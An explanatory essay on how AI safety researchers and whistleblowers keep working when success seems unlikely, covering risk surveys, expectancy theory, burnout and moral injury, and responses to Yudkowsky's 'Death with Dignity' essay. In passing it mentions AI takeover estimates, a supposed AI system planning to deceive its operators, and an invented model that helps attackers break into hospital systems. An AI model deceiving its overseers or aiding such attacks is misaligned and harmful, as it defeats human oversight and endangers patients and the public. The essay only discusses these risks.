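# How AI safety researchers and whistleblowers keep going when success is unlikely

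## Why unlikely success is hard to work for

AI safety researchers try to find, measure and reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. They work in AI companies, government institutes, universities and non-profits. The harms they study range from models that help criminals to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of these researchers, and some of their colleagues in other jobs, become whistleblowers, who are current or former insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

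Many AI safety researchers and whistleblowers expect that their own effort will probably not change the outcome, but their reasons can differ. A researcher may doubt that the field will prevent a catastrophe. She may think the field has a fair chance but doubt that her own work improves it. Or she may have found a specific danger and doubt that the manager or regulator she tells will act. The chances of success in these three cases can differ by a factor of many thousands, and a person can be hopeful about one while despairing of another.

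### How likely safety researchers think a good outcome is

People in the field do not necessarily expect to fail. The most recent survey of them was conducted in February 2026 by the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. Their mean estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 34% and their median was 25%, so the typical respondent thought humanity would probably avoid both.

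Answers varied widely, from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine people said 70% or more. Part of the disagreement is about what the words mean. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". In the comments below the results, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, put an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, those figures put the chance of a takeover that leads to extinction at roughly 9%, so the same person can sound moderately or gravely worried depending on which question he answers.

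The sample is also unusual. Commenters on the survey pointed out that people who think the risk is negligible seldom become AI safety leaders, and one argued that the guest list covered perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. He did not say whether this made the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. It may not have skewed them either way, because the groups that other commenters listed as under-represented include both campaigners for a pause in AI development, who tend to be more pessimistic, and academic machine-learning researchers, who tend to be less so.

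AI researchers in general give lower numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on a similar question. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts answered a narrower question about the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their median as 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

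Risk estimates from individual safety researchers at the large companies vary about as much as those from the summit guests. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures at second hand. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50%, with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. Others give no number, such as Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, who wrote that humanity "will be quite lucky" to find and keep to a safe path, in a post quoted in Common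 Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

These figures are all rough. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

They also don't measure the chance that the field *prevents* a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 25% as things stand and thinks it would be 35% if nobody worked on safety. She then gives a 75% chance that no catastrophe happens, but credits the field with only 10 percentage points of that. The other 65 points are the chance that there would have been no catastrophe anyway. Confidence in the field's methods is a separate question. An older survey, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, found that alignment researchers generally did not believe that current research was on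 track to solve the problem. Someone can hold that view and still expect a good outcome, for example because of regulation or because the problem turns out to be easier than it looks.

### What one person or one warning can change

The numbers are much smaller for a single career. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* proposes measuring them in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. The post models a field of 350 people that would ideally have 100,000. It assumes that growing from nobody to that size would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each new person reducing it by less than the one before. Under those assumptions, one additional career averts 49 microdooms, which is about a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

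The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple", and the answer depends heavily on the inputs. A logarithmic curve reproduces the figure of 49, but on the same curve the figure for the next recruit would fall to about 5 if the field were ten times larger. A second model in the post assumes that a tenth of the people account for nine-tenths of the impact. A member of that tenth would achieve 81 times as much as a member of the rest, and few people can know in advance which group they will join. The effect of a career could also be negative. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who suggests that well-meaning efforts to raise awareness of AI risk may have helped to speed up AI progress. We put little weight on 49 as an estimate, but any plausible figure for an ordinary career seems to be far below 1%.

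A warning differs in that it has an identifiable recipient, often gets an answer within weeks, and could in principle have a good chance of success. Insiders at AI companies still tend to doubt that it will work. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews in which employees suspected that a report would be ineffective or would make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders with concerns, looked at past cases in AI and the wider technology industry and found that most people had first raised the matter internally. They usually went outside the company after that failed.

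That finding is weaker evidence about the odds of success than it may seem, because collections of whistleblower cases over-represent failure. If a manager listens and fixes the problem, the employee has no reason to go further and rarely ends up in such a collection. Nobody appears to have a sound figure for how often AI companies heed an internal warning.

### Expected value and expectancy

One standard argument for working at long odds uses expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed. Take a person whose work has a one-in-a-million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise achieves nothing:

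0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected lives

Few doctors or firefighters save 8,000 people in a career, so by this measure the work is extremely valuable. Yet in 999,999 cases out of a million the worker saves nobody. Even in the remaining case she might never learn that she succeeded, because a catastrophe that somebody prevented looks much like one that was never going to happen. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. The group could reasonably call its effort worthwhile even though nearly all its members would retire without having succeeded.

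Philosophers dispute whether tiny probabilities should carry this much weight. Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) gives the classic objection. A stranger promises someone an astronomical reward in exchange for their wallet, and maximizing expected value seems to require handing it over, however implausible the promise. Hayden Wilkinson replied in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) that anyone who refuses all such gambles must at some point turn down a vastly larger prize because of a minute drop in its probability, which also looks unreasonable. The dispute may matter less here than it first appears, since hardly anybody thinks it fanatical to fasten a seat belt for a short drive, when the chance of a fatal crash is well under one in a million.

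Whatever its merits as a guide to what is worth doing, expected value does not describe what gets a person to her desk in the morning. For that, psychologists use the idea of expectancy, a person's belief that effort will lead to the result aimed at. The best-known account comes from Victor Vroom, whose *Work and Motivation* (1964) treated the strength of motivation as a product. In its common textbook form:

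motivation = expectancy × instrumentality × valence

Vroom split the path from effort to result into two steps. *Expectancy*, in his narrower sense, is the belief that effort will produce good performance, and it runs from 0 to 1. *Instrumentality* is the belief that good performance will lead to a further outcome. It runs from −1 to 1, since performing well can make an outcome less likely. *Valence* is how much satisfaction the person anticipates from that outcome, and it is negative for outcomes she wants to avoid.

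Two invented examples show how the formula works. A saleswoman thinks that hard work gives her a 0.8 chance of reaching her target, is 0.9 sure that reaching it earns a bonus, and rates the bonus at 8 on a scale up to 10. Her score is 0.8 × 0.9 × 8, or about 5.8. A safety researcher thinks that a year's effort has a 0.5 chance of producing a reliable test for deception in AI models, and that such a test has a 0.000002 chance of averting a catastrophe. She rates averting a catastrophe at 10, the maximum, so her score is 0.00001. Because the terms are multiplied, one factor close to zero makes the whole score close to zero, however skilled the person or important the goal.

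The researcher's two probabilities multiply to one in a million, as in the expected-value example, but that calculation came to 8,000 lives and this one comes to almost nothing. The entire difference is in the last term. Expected value uses the number of lives, so 8 billion lives count 8 billion times as much as one. Valence measures anticipated satisfaction, which does not grow in proportion to the number of lives, so a person can completely accept the arithmetic about 8 billion lives and still feel very little motivation. In a well-known experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

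For a whistleblower, the formula gives an even lower result, because retaliation (punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion, isolation or a lawsuit) adds a second outcome with a negative valence. Suppose an engineer is 0.9 sure he can write a clear report. He sees a 0.05 chance that the report stops a launch, which he values at 10, and a 0.5 chance that it damages his career, which he values at −6. The first outcome contributes 0.45 and the second −2.7, so the formula predicts that he will keep quiet.

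### Where the formula fails

Engineers in that position do sometimes write the report, and some people who think disaster likely do stay in AI safety. The nine summit respondents at 70% or above were still doing the work when they answered. They are weak evidence of how common such persistence is, since anyone who had despaired and left the field was unlikely to be at the summit.

The simplest fix is to count more outcomes. Vroom's original theory adds up the products for every outcome a person cares about, and besides affecting the fate of humanity, a year of research can bring a salary, an absorbing problem, the respect of colleagues, and being able to say that she tried. If a researcher is 0.9 sure that good work will leave her with a job she can defend to herself, and rates that at 6, it adds 2.7 to the total at the same 0.5 expectancy, which is 270,000 times as much as the catastrophe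 term. On this reading, she may have chosen the field for the large goal, but stays in it for nearer and more certain rewards.

We find this plausible, but if an analyst can add whatever outcomes are needed after seeing what somebody did, the formula fits any behaviour and explains none. A fair test has to measure the terms before the behaviour. Wendelien van Eerde and Henk Thierry pooled 77 studies of Vroom's theory in 1996 and found that multiplying the terms predicted no better than using them separately. The terms also correlated more strongly with people's intentions than with their effort or performance. Multiplying the terms is what makes motivation collapse when one of them nears zero, so the theory's most discouraging prediction is also one of its less well-supported parts.

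Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found over decades of experiments that people given specific, difficult goals outperform people given easy or vague ones, even though difficult goals are by definition less likely to be reached. Among people with the same goal, confidence still helps. But the benefit of difficult goals depends on commitment and on feedback about progress, and AI safety often offers little feedback. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?*, a 2026 poll run by a group that works on compassion in AI systems, only 3 of 73 respondents agreed that research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) was on track. One wrote that it was "notoriously difficult to say due to lack of clear feedback loops". Some people respond by measuring progress differently. A 2022 essay proposed scoring the field by the log-odds of survival, so that a small improvement in terrible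 odds counts as an achievement.

People also have motives that do not depend on results. Political scientists faced the same puzzle in explaining why people vote, since one ballot is very unlikely to decide a national election. In 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term to the calculation of whether voting is worthwhile, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty, which a voter gets whoever wins. A whistleblower who says she could not have lived with staying silent is describing a similar motive, because she values having spoken even if nobody listens.

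### Burnout, moral injury and moral distress

Such motives can keep people working for years without results, but they do not protect people from the harm the work does to them. Researchers distinguish several forms of this harm, which most people tend to lump together as burnout.

*Burnout* is a response to chronic work stress. The psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire became the standard measure in the 1980s, described three dimensions of it: exhaustion, cynicism about the work and the people it serves, and a sense of achieving little. The third is harder to interpret in AI safety, because a researcher who believes that her work will probably not affect the outcome may be right. A high score on that dimension cannot show whether she is burned out or judging her chances accurately. Exhaustion and cynicism are better signs of burnout in her case.

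The term *moral injury* comes from the study of soldiers. Brett Litz and colleagues (2009) defined it as the lasting harm that follows when people commit, fail to prevent, witness or learn of acts that violate their deeply held moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, in earlier work on Vietnam veterans, emphasized betrayal by someone in legitimate authority. The term now usually covers both.

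The term *moral distress* comes from nursing. The philosopher Andrew Jameton (1984) used it for the position of a nurse who knows the right thing to do but whose institution makes it nearly impossible. He later distinguished the frustration and anger people feel when they meet the obstacle from the distress that remains if they then fail to act.

An invented case shows how moral distress, moral injury and burnout differ. A red-teamer at an AI company attacks models to find out what harm they can be made to do. She discovers that a new model will help users break into hospital computers, and she recommends delaying the launch. Her manager keeps the launch date but promises her a fix, and she signs the launch form. She feels moral distress because she thinks a delay is right but has no power to order one. Two months later, criminals exploit the flaw, a hospital loses its systems for several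 days, and a patient dies. A year later she has a moral injury: she cannot forgive herself for signing the form, or her manager, who had promised the fix. A colleague of hers has never had a recommendation overruled, but he has tested models six days a week for eighteen months. He sleeps badly, calls the work theatre and thinks his reports achieve nothing. He has burnout, which in his case involves no moral violation.

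One person can suffer from all three, and they often overlap in practice. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Rest and a lighter load might help the man but would do little for his colleague in March, who needed the authority to stop a launch.

### Leaving or objecting

Someone in the tester's position also has to decide whether to stay. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, examines how people respond when an organisation gets worse. *Exit* means leaving. *Voice* means staying and objecting, in the hope of changing things. *Loyalty* is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice first. An objection carries more weight when managers believe that the person making it might otherwise leave. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses the critics it most needs.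 Hirschman also noticed that people can still be affected by an organisation after they leave it. Parents who move a child from a poor state school to a private one still live in a society that the state school helps to shape, so they have reason to care how well it does. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company is in much the same position, since she will still live with whatever the company releases.

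## The 2022 "Death with Dignity" essay and the replies to it

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, in 2000, and few people had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for longer. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, suggested how readers might keep working on it anyway, and proposed scoring AI safety by the log-odds of survival. People have been replying ever since, often with their own ways to keep going.

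### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky was as pessimistic about institutions as about the technical problem. The most he expected from research into what goes on inside AI models was that somebody at DeepMind would notice signs that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. Management would ask what to do, and nobody would know how to build a system that wouldn't deceive them. The project would continue because the evidence was uncertain and competitors were close behind.

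If survival is that unlikely, doubling the chance still leaves it close to zero, and Yudkowsky thought people would find it hard to work for so little visible change. He advised them to attach their feelings to a different goal, improving humanity's odds slightly. He called this dying with dignity. In his view, even a warning that managers ignore is worth something, because a world where somebody can give that warning is better able to use unexpected luck.

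Yudkowsky also wrote that dignity did not mean accepting death, lying to keep people calm, or breaking ethical rules in desperation. It also did not mean picking a long-shot plan and acting as if it were bound to work, on the grounds that nothing matters if it doesn't. He argued that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has only a 0.8% chance of being real.

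In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), the LessWrong writer Ruby offers a plausible account of why the change of goal might help. Ruby recalled Yudkowsky claiming that most people cannot work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70% chance of success. A pessimist cannot honestly feel 70% confident that humanity will survive, but might feel 70% confident of improving its odds a little. In terms of expectancy, Yudkowsky gave people a different goal without changing the estimated odds of survival. Ruby quoted the 70% figure from memory, and it is at best a rule of thumb.

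### Whether he meant it

The essay was published on April Fool's Day, which made it hard to interpret. Near the end, an imagined reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then adds that the essay is a preview of what he might need to say later if things get that desperate. Several readers could not tell what he believed, and some wondered whether MIRI had given up.

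A colleague at MIRI then posted a clarification approved by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time. According to the colleague, only the title and the answer about April Fool's Day were jokes. The rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, although "0%" was a loose way of writing a very low number. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity. The colleague had surveyed the researchers a year earlier. Only five replied, and they put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so even at MIRI some people saw a fair chance of success.

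*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) also treats most of the essay as serious, because Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days. Yudkowsky had also talked about trying to die with more dignity in a discussion that MIRI published in November 2021. There is therefore strong evidence for a serious reading. The ambiguity seems deliberate, since Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for readers who might otherwise panic.

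### What a bit of dignity is worth

Yudkowsky measured dignity in bits of log-odds. If *p* is the probability of survival, then:

log-odds in bits = log₂(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99, or −6.63 bits, and a 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, or −5.61 bits. Going from 1% to 2% adds about 1.01 bits. Going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.06 bits, so on this scale the first improvement is nearly 18 times as large.

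Both improvements add one percentage point to the chance of survival, so with 8 billion people alive, each averts 80 million expected deaths. Measuring progress in log-odds changes how it feels but not how much it is worth. One commenter on a later post missed this, arguing that raising the chance of survival from 5% to 5.0001% makes more of a difference than raising it from 51% to 51.0001%. The first change is larger in bits, but both avert the same number of expected deaths.

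The scale does have a real use when several people contribute. Each added bit doubles the odds, so from a starting point of 1% the chance of survival rises like this:

| Bits added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 39% | 56% |

The person who adds the first bit raises the chance by one point, from 1% to about 2%. But if six more bits follow, the final chance is 56%, and without hers it would be 39%, so her bit adds 17 points. She can count on that larger gain only if she expects the other six bits. One commenter pointed out that if she does expect them, her estimate should not have been 1% in the first place.

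The same commenter showed that maximizing log-odds literally can lead to bad choices. Suppose one policy gives a certain 0.5% chance of survival, while another has an even chance of leaving survival at 0.1% or at 1%, which averages 0.55%. The gamble saves more lives in expectation, but someone maximizing log-odds would choose the safe policy, because its log-odds are −7.6 bits and the gamble's average −8.3. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the measure for short-term use, while the odds are still very low and there are more chances to improve them. Over the long term, he wrote, people should aim to raise the absolute probability. He compared using the measure to a gambler staking a fraction of her money on each bet because she expects to make many more.

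### Hope as a motive

The essay affected readers in opposite ways. One wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they saw that nobody else had the problem under control. Another was in tears. A third replied, with an expletive, that aiming for dignity felt like giving up and that they would fight harder for a future they wanted. Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say repeatedly that every plan would fail, but Ladish did not know how common this was. Commenters are not a random sample of readers, so we can't tell from the replies which reaction was typical.

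Ladish wanted to keep hope without overstating the odds. He took his alternative, "playing to your outs", from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an out is a card that could still save a losing player. Suppose a player will lose on the next turn unless she draws one of three cards from the thirty left in her deck. She has a 10% chance of drawing one, so she plays to make the best use of those cards, even if that means she will lose by more in the other 90% of cases. She focuses on winning while knowing that she will probably lose.

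Ladish thought he was recommending the same strategy as Yudkowsky under a more motivating name. Some commenters disagreed. They argued that a *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe. Someone who mistakes the one route she can think of for the only route, they said, may take dangerous risks on it and damage other routes she never noticed. Another commenter imagined a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way. Ladish accepted that this was a real danger, but he thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans.

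### Working without hope

Other writers questioned whether people need hope to work. One later post on LessWrong separated three things that usually go together: epistemic hope (believing a plan will probably succeed), emotional hope (feeling good about the plan), and effort. A researcher may give her plan less than a 10% chance of success and still feel proud of herself and her colleagues for attempting it. Another may make the same estimate, feel frustrated with everyone around him, and put in just as much effort, perhaps out of habit, to impress his friends, or because he thinks of himself as someone who tries.

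The distinction explains why outsiders who heard low odds and a gloomy tone assumed MIRI had stopped trying. The distinction is less helpful for understanding how long people can keep going. Working hard while feeling hopeless and resentful is at least close to the cynicism that Maslach described as part of burnout, and the post contains no evidence about how people who work this way fare after a few years.

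*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects many other responses. Some people draw energy from the difficulty itself. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, compared the problem to a cliff face with no clear path up, and said part of him wants to climb it. One of a pair of posts by Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba advises readers to define victory as having done the best they could with what they had, so that their sense of who they are would not depend on whether they prevent the end of the world.

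Ruby's guide is about grief. He compared his expectation of doom to having a terminally ill relative, except that the illness also affects him and everyone he loves. He had become a parent the year before, and he wrote that he could not promise his daughter an adolescence. In a comment on the guide, he put the probability of doom at around 90% to 95%.

Ruby's method has two steps. The first is to allow the painful feelings, which he distinguishes from accepting the situation that causes them. A person may legitimately change how she feels by improving the situation or correcting a mistaken belief about it, but not by adopting a comforting falsehood or arranging never to think about the problem. Ruby found that when he stopped fighting the feelings, they often receded for a while. The second step is to pursue whatever is still worth having, including good meals, music and time with his child.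 He wrote that someone who has lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would not burn the last thousand.

Ruby gave several reasons for not quitting. He might be wrong about the odds, the future could be extremely good, and he wanted to make things easier for whoever could take advantage if luck improved. He also thought a good person would not retire to the countryside at this point, and he admitted that giving up would feel worse than carrying on. The method has risks, and he expected to err on the side of thinking about doom too much. One reader thought the guide resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, because Ruby seemed to keep a belief in doom constantly in mind as a kind of duty.

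A 2023 post described a calmer state. Its writer found that he could contemplate a doom he believed he could not prevent, feel at peace, and still reason about how to prevent it. He got there by no longer wishing the prospect away or looking for scraps of hope. He compared this to video games that the player always loses in the end, which people still play hard and enjoy. He acknowledged that players of these games can see how far they got, and that AI safety seldom offers anything similar. He first thought the feeling might be a fluke, but in an update at the end of April 2023 he reported that thoughts of doom had lost almost all their power to upset him. This is one person's account over a short period, and he credited meditation for the change, so readers who don't meditate may not be able to reach the same state.

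One commenter, a researcher and parent, defended anger. He agreed that calm can be healthy, but wrote that fury at people who impose such risks on everyone else made him more motivated and drew him towards colleagues who felt the same. He added that outsiders often take a lack of anger to mean that a speaker does not believe what he is saying. He also listed the drawbacks of outrage, including tribalism, confirmation bias and sometimes violence. The post's author answered that anger makes him trust an argument less, and that a campaign based on it could recruit many people who could not explain why AI was dangerous. Both may be right about different tasks, since anger seems better suited to organising a protest than to checking whether a safety method works.

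### Guilt

Guilt is a common motive in a field whose members think billions of lives are at stake, because any evening off can look like a failure to save somebody. Soares had already argued against relying on it in *Replacing Guilt*, a series of essays he wrote mostly in 2015. He thought guilt works best as a threat that people rarely have to carry out. For example, the prospect of guilt can stop a man from stealing without making him suffer much. But a researcher who feels guilty every week about how little she has done is suffering without changing her behaviour.

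Soares's remedy was for people to act on what they want instead of on obligation. He asked readers to notice what they would care about if nobody were making them care, and to work for that. He wrote that people can also learn what they care about from despair, since they only despair over something they think is worth saving. He saw no use in feeling guilty about a past mistake after learning from it.

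Soares and Sabien appear to disagree about results. Scammell and DivineMango quote Soares as saying that nature will measure people only by what happens, while Sabien's definition of victory depends entirely on effort. Someone could hold both views by choosing what to do next based on expected results and judging herself by her effort. That seems sensible for a person who can do little about most of what determines the outcome. She would still have to keep asking what her work will achieve, even when her self-respect no longer depends on the answer.

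### Whether the work still helps

People who become comfortable with failure may stop asking that question. One critic of the 2023 post on equanimity objected that, in Yudkowsky's scheme, people earn dignity only by actually improving the odds, not by trying. The critic added that a person who believes her project has literally no chance of helping should look for a better one. The post's writer agreed. He replied that he had described an extreme case to show that people can stay calm and productive even there, and that he still meant to choose whichever work was most likely to matter.

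The concern applies to most of these methods. A researcher who judges herself by effort can spend years on a hopeless project with a clear conscience. Another commenter thought that some people had already given up privately and kept pretending to work because they were anxious and did not know what else to do. People can also lose touch with the goal without despairing. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky had complained that researchers choose projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper, which he thought ruled out real progress from the start.

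Nobody can measure the chance of human survival accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%, so a researcher who credits herself with a bit has only her own opinion to go on. This makes counting bits a weak safeguard, even though it rewards results in principle. She can use more modest tests, such as whether other researchers use her method, whether an AI company changed a decision because of it, or whether a prediction she wrote down in advance came true. Passing these tests wouldn't prove that she has made a catastrophe less likely, but if she fails them year after year, she has reason to move to something else.

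### When quitting makes sense

One commenter on the essay compared some alignment researchers to a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. As the evidence against time travel grows, he refuses to stop because so much is at stake. The commenter thought the man should work on something possible, such as flying cars.

However, whether someone should keep working depends on how much their work changes the chance of overall success, not on how low that chance is. The man with the time machine should stop because his work adds nothing to his chance. Suppose a researcher thinks humanity has a 2% chance, and that her work adds one in ten million to it. Counting only people now alive, the expected value of her work is 800 lives. If she thought humanity had a 60% chance and her work added the same amount, it would still be 800. She should compare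 that figure with what else she could do. If she could save 2,000 lives in expectation by working on pandemics, she has a good reason to leave AI safety, and she would have had the same reason at 60%.

The overall odds matter indirectly, because the same effort may raise the chance of survival less when survival is very unlikely. A project that adds one bit of log-odds raises a 1% chance to 2% but a 50% chance to 67%. Yudkowsky planned his own effort this way. He wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, had partly burned himself out, did not regret it, and was now trying a little less hard. Someone who valued every bit equally would not have had this reason to ease off, so he seems to have used ordinary probability to decide how hard to work and log-odds to keep up his spirits. Ruby also thought that people should sacrifice less of their present lives when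 survival is very unlikely.

Mood makes the calculation unreliable. Ruby observed that depression lowers a person's estimate of nearly everything, so when a researcher feels hopeless, her hopelessness may reflect depression more than the state of the field. Another forum commenter deals with this by ranking his options once, starting on the best, and not revisiting the odds until he gets important new information. This keeps him from resigning after a bad week, but he might miss a slow decline in which no single development seems important.

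She may also leave for her own sake. The calculation covers only what her work does for other people, and someone whose health is failing can reasonably stop even when the total is higher for staying.

### Research on giving up goals

Psychologists have studied what happens to people who let go of goals they cannot reach. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues (2003) distinguished two abilities. *Goal disengagement* means withdrawing both effort and commitment, so a person who stops trying but still longs for the result has only partly disengaged. *Goal reengagement* means finding other goals that matter and starting to pursue them.

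The researchers used a questionnaire about how people usually react when they have to stop pursuing something important. They gave it to 115 undergraduates, 120 younger and older adults, and 45 parents, some of whom had a child with cancer. People who scored higher on each ability tended to have greater well-being. The studies were small, and each surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether letting go made people feel better or feeling better made it easier to let go.

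Gregory Miller and Wrosch (2007) followed 90 adolescents for a year and measured C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. It rose in those who found it hard to abandon unattainable goals. Following people over time makes it less likely that inflammation caused the difficulty in abandoning goals, but some other difference between the adolescents could still explain the result.

This research is of limited help to AI safety researchers. It concerns unreachable goals, whereas averting an AI catastrophe is at worst unlikely. It also measures the well-being of the person who gives up, but if a useful safety researcher quit, most of the harm would fall on other people. Perhaps its most relevant idea is that giving up one goal and taking up another are separate abilities, since a person can abandon a method and keep the purpose it served.

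### What Yudkowsky and Soares did next

MIRI did something close to this. It began a new push in technical research in 2017, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", and MIRI repeated that verdict in its 2024 strategy update. When Yudkowsky published his essay in April 2022, he did not see politics as a way out either. He wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. A commenter objected that if technical alignment had almost no chance and a serious attempt at regulation had a better one, people should attempt regulation.

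In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote an article in *Time* calling for a moratorium on training more powerful AI systems. The next day, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he had proposed something that governments were unlikely to adopt. Yudkowsky said he had assumed the idea had no popular support, but friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. Not even trying seemed to him foolish and lacking in dignity.

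MIRI followed him in its strategy, announcing in its April newsletter that its new top priority was public communication and policy change (MIRI, 2024). The institute had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. It still supported some technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. Yudkowsky was still writing in 2026, when his posts included "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction" in April and another on superintelligence in May.

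The dignity framing is a poor explanation for their persistence. Both men had an institute, an audience and colleagues who shared their views, which most researchers lack. Soares had also been working despite low odds of success well before the essay. The *Financial Times* reported in 2014 that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% for a time after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and then fell again.

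## How common strain is: the 2026 survey and the reports from testing staff

The public replies to Yudkowsky's essay cannot show how common such feelings are, because most people in the field did not write one. A 2026 survey gives a wider but rough view. Spencer Greenberg, who runs the psychological tools website Clearer Thinking, described it in July on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling large global problems.

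Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, on factory farming and other neglected problems, or on building the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Each question got about 60 to 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Respondents were mostly between 25 and 45 and had typically worked in their field for less than ten years.

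### What the respondents reported

Respondents went through a list of psychological challenges and marked those they faced in their work. The median person marked six.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
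| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

About half (52%) said these challenges harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, was surprised by this and asked whether the questionnaires had missed something. Greenberg replied that these disorders are particular patterns of symptoms, and that people can struggle a good deal without fitting them.

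The 59% said they had some experience of burnout, which does not mean they all had it in Maslach's sense when they answered. Greenberg noted that the word can cover anything from lost motivation to feeling too stressed to function. Difficulty switching off is probably a more informative answer, since most people mean roughly the same thing by it. It is also easy to explain, because many people in the field have friends and housemates who do the same work.

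Rodriguez had separately spoken to a couple of therapists whose clients mostly work on existential risk. They said people often feel a kind of high when they first become convinced that the risks are real. Rodriguez said she had felt it too, because she had learned something important that few others took seriously and the ideas were as interesting as a good science-fiction novel. Later, according to the therapists, some people settle into a constant low-grade state of emergency in which they check the news compulsively and feel that they can't slow down.

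According to Greenberg, this state prepares a person for drastic action against an immediate danger. It helps someone escape a burning building, but AI safety researchers may have to work on their problem for years, and during that time it disturbs rest and even digestion. He compared the researchers to Olympic athletes, who build real rest into their training even if winning is all they care about.

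### How much weight the figures can bear

Even if Greenberg had drawn his respondents at random, the margin of error for groups of this size would be about 8 to 13 percentage points in each direction. Chance could easily explain the gap between imposter syndrome (60%) and anxiety (54%), but not the gap between switching off (68%) and fear of death (22%).

Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people under strain have more reason to fill in a survey about strain. Suppose 42% of people in these fields have experienced some burnout, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to respond. In a group of 100, the 42 would count double and the other 58 once, so 84 of every 142 responses, or 59%, would report burnout. A fairly modest difference in willingness to answer would therefore make a minority look like a clear majority.

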